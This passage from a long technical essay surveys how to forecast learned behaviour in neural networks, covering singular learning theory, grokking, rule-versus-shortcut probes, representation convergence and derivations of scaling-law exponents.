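The most obvious objection is that the theory describes Bayesian learning, whereas engineers train networks with SGD. Murfet agrees that no rigorous argument connects more data in the theory with more training steps in practice. Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory, considers this a minor problem because SGD behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. Someone who replied to Skalse's essay argues that the difference matters more than most people realize, since networks that could learn modular addition sometimes memorize the training examples instead. Pakman and colleagues also give some reason for caution, because they compared random and trained networks and found a large gap when data were scarce.

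Skalse's main objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) is that a low λ need not mean a simple function. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and computes f(x) = (1 − w³)·g(x), where g is a very complicated function with an average square of 1. The network outputs g(x) at w = 0 and always outputs 0 at w = 1. The weight can move by 0.1 from w = 0 before the squared error reaches one in a million, but only by about 0.0003 from w = 1. So the complicated function has the lower λ, 1/6 compared with 1/2 for the function that is always 0.

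Skalse thinks low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but argues that this is an extra assumption. Skalse adds that anyone who assumes random weights favour simple functions no longer needs the theory to explain why networks do well on new data.

In the discussion of Skalse's essay, Murfet replied that λ measures how hard a function is to specify in a given model, and was never meant to measure the function's complexity in general. He agreed that the theory does not explain why neural networks in particular do well on natural data, and said it was most promising for understanding sudden changes during learning, where Skalse also expects it to be useful. So a forecaster should compare λ only between solutions in the same architecture, and the solution with the lower λ may not be the one a person would call simpler.

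### What to measure before the switch

To predict a switch, a forecaster has to name the competing solutions and measure the loss and complexity of each on the same data. The loss is easy to measure if someone can build a model that uses only one of the solutions. Complexity is harder to measure, because estimating λ requires weights that already compute the solution, which the model doesn't have before the switch. The forecaster also needs to know how much evidence a given number of training steps provides, which Wurgaft and colleagues learned by fitting constants to earlier runs.

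As of December 2026, nobody appears to have correctly predicted when more data would change the function a large language model learns. The successful predictions were for small networks with two or three known solutions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, describes the work on tracking jumps in λ as preliminary and mostly limited to relatively small networks.

A forecaster can still roughly estimate when the switch will happen by training small models on data that isolate the better rule. Suppose these tests show that the better rule takes 2,000 extra bits to encode, and it saves 5 bits on each relevant example. If one example in 10,000 is relevant, the rule saves an average of 0.0005 bits per example, and the model should switch to it after about 4 million examples. If one in 1,000 were relevant, the switch should come after about 400,000.

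The switch may come earlier in a large pretrained model. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks had a smaller penalty for complexity, and Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the penalty for a complex rule by supplying some of its parts. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct the estimate, so the forecast should be a range that extends well below 4 million.

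## Testing whether a model learned a rule or a set of shortcuts

Suppose two models each answer 95% of a benchmark's questions correctly. One applies a general rule but gets one question in 20 wrong. The other uses hundreds of narrow shortcuts that together cover 95% of the questions. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between them because its questions resemble the training data. On a new kind of question, the first model should still get about 95% right, while the second will mostly guess.

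Whether a model learned a rule or a set of shortcuts matters to a forecast because a rule carries over to new cases, while a model that relies on shortcuts has to learn more of them. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 but 10^40 pairs with up to 20 digits each. A model that has learned the rule for addition might handle the longer numbers with little extra training, while one that has learned patterns in two-digit sums would need to learn a great many more patterns.

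Researchers can look for a rule inside the network, see how the model adapts to a new task that the rule would make easy, or change the inputs until the shortcuts stop working.

### A small network that learned a rule

The best-understood example is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The networks soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. Their accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

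The researchers then worked out what one network was computing:

- It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes a·k/113 of a full turn.
- It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
- It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.

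With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the network uses the rule, because the researchers changed the computation and observed the effect on the answers.

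The trigonometric circuit formed gradually, while the network was still doing badly on new sums. Accuracy jumped later, when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues tracked this process by measuring the loss with only the five frequencies and the loss without them, and both measures showed steady progress before the jump. A forecaster could use such measures to anticipate a similar jump in another network, but only after someone has worked out the rule that network learns.

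A search inside a network can also miss a rule. Researchers had found no clear pattern in networks that multiply on a clock face, and some concluded that these networks use a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the missing pattern to the researchers' use of a mathematical tool that suits addition but not multiplication. A more suitable tool shows that the networks convert multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5.

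### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and what they learn is less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with that component's output on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic.

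Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Together with a neuron for results ending in 8, it would make 158, 168 and 178 the strongest candidates, and neurons for other patterns could single out 158. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to such patterns, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

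Switching off one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The drop was smaller on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, it usually had enough relevant heuristics, but they gave the right answer too little support. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics developed gradually during training, with no sign of a different method before them.

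Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to a rule in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a position on a line with positions on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. When a model adds 47 and 38, the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, 5, and the circle that repeats every 100 gives the position of the whole sum, 85.

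"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers when it adds, by replacing its internal representation of a number with a fitted helix. This raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original representation and 3.1 for a polynomial fit. But the paper could not identify the exact step that combines two helices into one. The helix also did worse than a standard statistical summary on three of five other tasks, so the models probably store something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

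The two accounts partly agree. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic, and it also detects a position on the circle of ten. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one path approximates the sum while another computes its last digit. However, Nikankin and colleagues consider the circular features only part of the mechanism.

GPT-J's method of addition is inexact, whether it is better described as a rule or a set of shortcuts. The model correctly answers 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. It also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones. A forecaster who knew only that the model uses trigonometry might wrongly expect its addition to be reliable and to work on longer numbers.

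### Teaching the model a related task

A more ambitious question is whether a model has learned a world model, meaning an account of the hidden state that produces its data. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he knew their orbits were ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems other than planetary orbits.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer makes the same step. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

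They then trained copies of the model on small sets of examples from new tasks. In each task, the answer was a simple function of the planet's state, which consists of its relative position, relative velocity and the masses. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for planets in similar states. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

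In another test, the researchers taught the model to predict the force on a planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The correct formula is Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true state led to Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

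In a similar test with the board game Othello, the networks almost always chose legal moves. When the researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the real one. The networks had apparently learned just enough about the board to choose a legal move. Networks that did better on the test also tended to do better on new tasks about the board, which supports using such tests in a forecast.

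Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the experiment with three leading language models of the time: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing forces. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces.

Someone who recognizes the inverse-square law needs only one of the ten values to calculate the force at any other position. In the published example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun is 728, so the law's constant is 728 × 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 657, so the force should be 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were poor, even though the training data for all three included a great deal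 about gravity. The test covered only five solar systems, and a forecaster would have to repeat it on current models, which are much stronger.

### Why the orbit model missed Newton's law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those for distant bins, and the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute a force that depends on them.

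Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training, so that small errors would not build up. The amount of history the model could see then determined what it learned:

| Positions the model could see | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's method needs only two positions, because the last two positions and the force determine the next one. With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. The ellipse-fitting model made smaller prediction errors because its method is less sensitive to noise, so choosing the model with the best predictions would have selected the one that had learned less physics.

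Liu and colleagues showed that the force can be calculated from the network's internal values with a simple formula. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would apply the law to a new task, which Liu's result doesn't establish. But modest changes to the inputs greatly changed what the network represented, and this undermines a forecast that transformers can't learn such laws. A negative result from one of these probes applies to a particular combination of architecture, data format and training.

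### Changing the inputs

The simplest test is to give the model longer or otherwise unfamiliar problems. It requires no access to the weights, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

A model can fail this test even on a task as simple as copying. Teney and colleagues trained a standard transformer to repeat sequences of up to ten tokens, and it failed completely on longer ones. Changing how the model represents positions helped somewhat, and tuning the architecture for longer sequences helped further, but accuracy still fell as length increased.

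In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to handle longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language they designed, made up of operations that a transformer can easily carry out on inputs of any length.

For example, if no token repeats, a model can copy a sequence of any length by finding the token it just wrote and writing the one that follows. But in the sequence 2 8 5 8 3, the token after 8 could be 5 or 3, so the model has to keep track of its position. As the conjecture predicts, transformers copied longer sequences well when no token repeated and poorly when tokens did.

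The conjecture leaves room for judgement about what counts as a short program. In 2024, Xinting Huang and colleagues replaced it with a theorem about an idealized learner. Among the transformers that are correct on all inputs up to some length, this learner chooses the simplest under a particular measure. For a precisely defined class of tasks, if that length is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on inputs twice as long. Real training may not find the simplest transformer, but the theory correctly predicted success and failure on a range of small tasks. A forecaster can use it to decide which extrapolations to trust if the model is trained from scratch and the task is simple enough to analyse.

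In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other large models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem that requires planning ahead. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Models trained further on small problems did almost perfectly on problems of the same size but failed on larger ones. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of solutions in their training data rather than applying a general procedure.

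Part of such a drop would occur even if the model had learned a rule, because longer problems have more steps where an error can occur. Multiplying three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, so 59% accuracy overall corresponds to about 94% on each. Multiplying four-digit numbers takes 16 products. At the same error rate, accuracy would be 0.59^(16/9), or 39%, far above GPT-4's 4%. The gap fits the researchers' explanation, but GPT-4's tokenizer may also have contributed, because it encodes a three-digit number as one token and a four-digit number as two.

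Anyone who used this result to forecast later models would have been wrong within a year and a half. In September 2024, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, could multiply numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy. GPT-4o, which answered more directly, struggled beyond four digits. o1's success doesn't refute the diagnosis of GPT-4, because writing out steps changes the computation. Current models can also run code, which makes the length of the numbers almost irrelevant. A forecaster should therefore test a model with the tools and room for reasoning it will have when people use it.

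Failure on longer inputs is good evidence that a model can't apply the rule reliably under those conditions. Success is harder to interpret, because a commercial model may have seen similar problems in training. A forecaster can reduce this risk by generating new problems at random and making them much longer than any likely to appear in its training data.

### Whether separate networks learn the same things

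A forecaster can more plausibly assume that next year's model will have a rule found in today's if separately trained networks tend to learn the same things. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that they do. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that models' internal representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even across different architectures and between models trained on images and models trained on text. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical representation of reality.

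Researchers can measure how similarly an image model and a language model represent things by comparing neighbours. For each of 1,000 captioned pictures, they list the ten others that the image model represents most similarly, then do the same for the captions in the language model. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance, so sharing 20% would be evidence of agreement. Other measures compare the similarities among all the pictures at once, which also tests whether the overall arrangement matches.

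Some of the apparent convergence came from the measurement. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so larger models have more chances of a high score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for such effects by shuffling the items and measuring how much similarity was left. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after the correction, agreement about how far apart items were (global similarity) largely stopped growing with model size, while agreement about which items were close to each other still increased.

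*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this result. It shows that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove a trend in global similarity, so global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence in general overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

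Two models with similar representations may use different methods. Both might place 47 close to 48, while one adds using points on a circle and the other looks up stored sums. Researchers have disagreed about whether networks learn the same algorithm even for clock-face addition. Some networks add the angles, as in Nanda's study, others average the two points on the circle (the "pizza" method), and some do both.

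*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to certain parts of the clock face, and together the groups identify one number. On a clock with 91 hours, for instance, 10 is the only number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks combine information in a similar way, but each group narrows the answer down only approximately.

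Whether networks converge depends on how much detail we include when describing them. A forecaster can reasonably assume that future models will agree with current ones about which things are alike. The evidence that they will use the same method is much weaker, and it doesn't establish that they will fail on the same problems.

### From a small model to a large one

A model's size can change how it learns, even when the task and architecture stay the same. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division (division with numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock). The smallest couldn't learn the task. Somewhat larger ones generalized without delay, even though they had room to memorize the training data. Even larger ones memorized first and generalized later.

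The explanation they tested is a race between memorizing and finding the rule. They measured how long each model took to memorize random answers, and fitted this formula:

time to memorize ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f) passes through the data

Here f is the share of the model's storage capacity that the answers would fill. For a clock with 113 hours, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits. These transformers can store roughly 0.785 bits per parameter, so a model with 110,000 parameters would use half its capacity to memorize the answers and take about 3,100 passes to do it. A model with 1.1 million parameters would use a twentieth of its capacity and take about 21 passes. The time needed to find the rule falls less steeply with size, so larger models memorize the answers before they find the rule.

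The model size at which the two times were equal tracked the size at which grokking began, with a consistent offset. Song and Ye's formulas, based on clocks of up to 139 hours, also predicted that no model of any size would consistently grok on clocks of more than about 168 hours. Their experiments on clocks of 197 and 199 hours matched this prediction. Someone who had tested only the smallest successful models would have concluded that networks learn this rule without memorizing first, which is false for the larger ones.

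*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that grokking also occurs in language models of practical size, but at different times for different groups of data. The average over all the data could look smooth even as the model switches from memorizing to generalizing on one topic after another. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of other sizes may add numbers differently, and that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time needs extra steps to assemble them.

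To find out whether a result carries over to larger models, a forecaster can repeat the test on several sizes of model from one family. Suppose the training problems have up to ten digits, and the test records the length at which accuracy falls to half. If that length is 11 digits for a small model, 11 for one ten times larger and 12 for one 100 times larger, more parameters alone are unlikely to produce the general rule. If it rises from 11 to 18 and then to 40, the larger models are probably applying something close to the rule, and the forecaster can reasonably expect the next one to handle 50 digits.

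## Predicting how fast the loss will fall

Forecasters also predict the loss of large models by training smaller ones from the same family, fitting a curve to the results and extending it. The curve's exponent determines how much each further increase in data or compute will help, and theorists disagree about what sets it. Some derive it from statistics of the training text, others from the way transformers compute. Better data could make the loss fall faster at every scale if the exponent comes from the text, but would only lower the level from which the loss falls if it comes from the transformer.

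AI companies have begun to publish their models' losses. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing developers' models by loss and released OpenAI's figures (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Both companies plotted loss over time, while compute, data and training methods were all changing, so these curves can't be used to measure a scaling exponent.

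### The formula and its floor

The usual formula comes from the Chinchilla study of 2022, in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have. The other two terms are the excess loss from limited model size and limited data.

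Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the formula to the Chinchilla results and found E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367, with loss measured in natural logarithms. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 1.97. Doubling both the model and the data cuts the loss above E by 22%, from 0.156 to 0.122, but the total loss by less than 2%.

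Because E is most of the total, a forecaster who leaves it out gets the wrong exponent. Suppose E is 1.8, the excess loss starts at 0.4, and eight times the data halves it, which corresponds to an exponent of 1/3. The forecaster fits a plain power law to the first two results and extends it:

| Amount of data | True loss | Power law without E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
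| 64 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| 512 | 1.85 | 1.65 |

Fitting a plain power law gives an exponent of 0.046 instead of 0.333, because most of the loss is a constant that more data can't reduce. Even with this smaller exponent, the long-range forecast is too optimistic, because a plain power law keeps falling toward zero. At 512 times the data, it predicts a lower loss than a perfect model would have.

Real results show the same distortion. For the Pythia models, Barkeshli and colleagues found that including E nearly doubled the fitted exponent and cut the squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They note that the total loss should follow a curve, not a straight line, on a plot with logarithmic axes.

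Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed amount of compute, C, can go toward a larger model or more data. With the best split between the two, the excess loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The refitted values give a compute exponent of 0.178. When Barkeshli and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network fitted to the same results, they got 0.16.

Even with E, the formula is only an approximation, because it treats the effects of size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it makes systematic errors for models trained on very little data or unusually large amounts. Adding one exponent that lets size and data interact cut the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Barkeshli and colleagues got a much closer fit to the Chinchilla results by giving each model size its own data exponent. Most of these exponents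 were between 0.3 and 0.6, so the single data exponent fitted to a model family depends partly on the choice of formula.

### Exponents from the structure of the data

The most common explanation is that networks learn the strongest or most frequent patterns in the data first, and that the strength or frequency of the remaining patterns declines as a power law. The loss then also falls as a power law, with an exponent determined by the data.

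The kernel regime gives the simplest derivation. There, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt), so after a training time t the network has learned most patterns with λ above 1/t. Suppose the k-th eigenvalue is k^(−a), and the k-th pattern contributes an amount proportional to k^(−b) to the target, with b above 1:

- The network has learned the patterns for which k^(−a) is above 1/t, which are the first t^(1/a).
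- The contributions of all later patterns add up to about t^(−(b−1)/a), which is the remaining error.

If a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponent is 0.25. But a forecaster can't simply measure a and b for a large language model, because its features change during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* notes that this can alter the exponent.

In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to how often patterns occur. They assume that the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−z). This is Zipf's law, which word frequencies roughly follow. In D examples, the k-th pattern should appear about D·k^(−z) times, so the data cover roughly the first D^(1/z) patterns. The total frequency of the rest is about D^(−(z−1)/z), which is D^(−1/6) if z = 1.2 and D^(−1/3) if z = 1.5. If a network must see each pattern several times to learn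 it, only the coefficient changes.

This account predicts that removing rare patterns from the data will increase z, and therefore the exponent. But the "patterns" are an abstraction, and nobody knows how to list them for real text. Since every exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of z, a good fit to a loss curve is weak evidence for the theory. The quanta model, which treats the patterns as separate skills, uses the same sum over the rare ones.

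Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a geometric explanation. Suppose the inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, even though each input consists of many more numbers:

- A network with N parameters divides the surface into about N regions, each about N^(−1/d) wide.
- If it fits a straight-line approximation in each region, the error in its output grows with the square of the width, so it falls as N^(−2/d).
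- The loss grows with the square of that error, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

An exponent of 1/3 therefore corresponds to 12 dimensions, and 1/6 to 24. In the general version that Zhao and Ren (2026) give in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, smoother functions and more reuse of parameters both raise the exponent. They also give an example in which the architecture raises it. Many properties of a molecule stay the same when it moves or turns in space, so a network with this symmetry built in has six fewer dimensions to cover. If d is 30, the exponent rises by a quarter, from 4/30 to 4/24. For text, it isn't clear what d should describe, because sequences of separate tokens have no obvious manifold, as Barkeshli and colleagues point out.

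### Predicting an exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to calculate a language model's exponent. The derivation starts from how much of the preceding text a model can use. A word often carries some information about another word 50 tokens later, but the connection is too weak to distinguish from chance in a small dataset.

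Their derivation uses two measurements of the text. The strength of the correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ), where n is the number of earlier tokens a predictor can see. (This β describes the text and is different from the β in the Chinchilla formula.) For a dataset of P tokens:

- Random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2).
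- A correlation is detectable only if it exceeds this noise, so the longest usable context satisfies n^(−β) = P^(−1/2). This gives n = P^(1/2β).
- With that much context, the excess loss is n^(−γ), which equals P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured these quantities in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and in a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiText:

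| Dataset | β | γ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times the data should make the usable context 3.7 times as long and cut the excess loss by 35%.

They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within the uncertainties, over most of the range for TinyStories and all of it for WikiText. The theory, which has no constants to adjust, also predicts how the loss at each context length should depend on the amount of data. When the researchers rescaled these curves by the predicted amounts, the curves collapsed onto a single one. This collapse is a stricter test of the theory than matching one slope.

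These results may not extend to current models, because the largest dataset made only a few tens of tokens of context usable, whereas current models read 100,000 tokens or more. If the TinyStories slope held, going from 30 usable tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much data. The slope may not hold, because the correlations in WikiText already change slope after about 32 tokens, and the researchers used only the part before that change.

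The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the available context well. The results for contexts of up to 12 tokens support this, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. Finally, a forecaster can't get the exponent from the text alone. There are too many possible contexts to count directly, so measuring γ takes a well-trained model.

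### Exponents from the way transformers compute

Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents hardly depend on the text. They trace the excess loss to limits on training time, width and depth, and derive a fixed exponent for each.

The limit on training time comes from softmax, the operation that turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. If one token's score is higher by 1, its probability is 2.7 times as large, and if it is higher by 5, about 148 times. To be nearly certain, a model needs large gaps between its scores, so training has to increase their overall scale, s. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derive what follows, in essence like this:

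- Once s is large, most of the remaining loss comes from near ties between the two highest scores. Increasing s widens every gap, so the share of inputs with near ties is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss.
- The slope of 1/s is −1/s², so gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to 1/s².
- Growth at that rate makes s proportional to t^(1/3), where t is the training time.
- The loss therefore falls as t^(−1/3).

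Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. Most large models are trained on each piece of text about once, so training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, and the data exponent is also 1/3. The argument applies only while s is large but still well below the scale that would match the true probabilities. In a toy network with 128 possible outputs, the loss followed the predicted power law when the correct probabilities were concentrated on a few outputs. When the probabilities were more even, the loss fell much faster, almost exponentially.

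The original work placed the bottleneck in the final layer. In September 2026, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore placed it instead in attention, which uses softmax to set how much weight each earlier token gets, in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*. In a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the scores in some attention heads grew roughly as the cube root of training time, while those in the final layer did not. They also trained a small model in a way that bypassed the final softmax, and its loss still ended with an exponent of about 1/3. Both mechanisms predict this exponent, so a loss curve that has it can't show which mechanism caused it.

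The limit on width comes from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of width m can represent only m features at right angles to one another. If it represents many more, their directions overlap, and each feature interferes with the others. The squared overlap between random directions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this by varying the amount of superposition in a small network that had to compress and reconstruct lists of features. With little superposition, the network stored the most frequent features and ignored the rest, and the exponent depended on the feature frequencies, as in the data-based theories. With strong superposition, the loss fell as about 1/m for many different frequency distributions. But when common features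 were far more frequent than rare ones, the exponent rose above 1 and again depended on the data. Four families of language models showed strong superposition and losses close to the 1/m rule.

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, offer a rival account of the effect of width. Their model predicts each token from the one before and represents tokens as fixed random vectors in a low-dimensional space. They derived how its loss depends on width, vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent of the token frequencies, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. So word frequencies may still affect how much a model gains from being wider.

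Averaging may limit how quickly the loss falls as layers are added. If ℓ layers make similar small corrections with independent errors, the average squared error is proportional to 1/ℓ. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found roughly this relationship in language models but could not rule out other causes. If each layer instead took a small step along a smooth path, the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) investigates whether the nonlinear part of attention explains the 1/ℓ relationship. An earlier theory left out that part and found a depth exponent that depends on the data.

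### From three limits to an exponent of 1/6

Adding the three limits gives the formula

L = E + c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

where the c's are coefficients. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³, so the last two terms both fall as N^(−1/3). The best way to spend compute is then to increase N and D equally, each as C^(1/2). The whole excess loss falls as C^(−1/6).

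At the best allocation, half of the excess loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. An excess loss of 0.12, for example, would consist of 0.06 from limited training, 0.04 from limited width and 0.02 from limited depth.

Liu and Gore fitted formulas of this kind to three separately trained model families, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, and all three fit well. When they let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The compute exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, lies between the two values that Barkeshli and colleagues got from the Chinchilla results with other methods.

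The evidence on width and depth is weaker. The Pythia fit used only six models, and Farseer increases width and depth in exact proportion, so its results can't separate their effects. The Chinchilla fit left out models trained on little data, because the formula should hold only for large, well-trained models. That condition is fair, but it gives researchers some freedom to choose where the formula begins to apply.

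### Power laws from data that have none

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power laws in the loss require power laws in the data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point in random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Any two points were equally likely to be linked, and a walk was equally likely to follow any link from its current point, so neither the graph nor the walks followed a power law. The loss still fell as a power law, which fitted the results far better than an exponential curve did.

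They repeated the experiment with increasingly realistic text:

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from the frequencies of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 0.35 | 0.51 |

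These results are a problem for both explanations. The graph shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data has none. But the exponent for model size fell by half between the simplest text and the text written by a two-layer transformer, although the networks had the same design. This would not happen if only the coefficients depended on the data. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 for all four kinds of text, which fits a fixed exponent but not the value of 1/3.

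The drop to 0.35 for web pages may be partly due to the training method, because those models used a different rule for setting the starting weights and step sizes. With the rule used in the other text experiments, the exponent for web pages was about 0.5. The size exponents also can't be compared directly with 1/3, because the larger networks were wider but no deeper. Whether the pattern holds for large models is unknown.

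### What the exponents mean for a forecast

The proposed exponents have these consequences:

| Exponent | Cut in excess loss from doubling | Cut from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (training data, Liu and Gore) | 21% | 54% | 8 times |
| 0.185 (training data, TinyStories) | 12% | 35% | 42 times |
| 0.141 (training data, WikiText) | 9% | 28% | 136 times |
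| 1/6 (compute, Liu and Gore) | 11% | 32% | 64 times |

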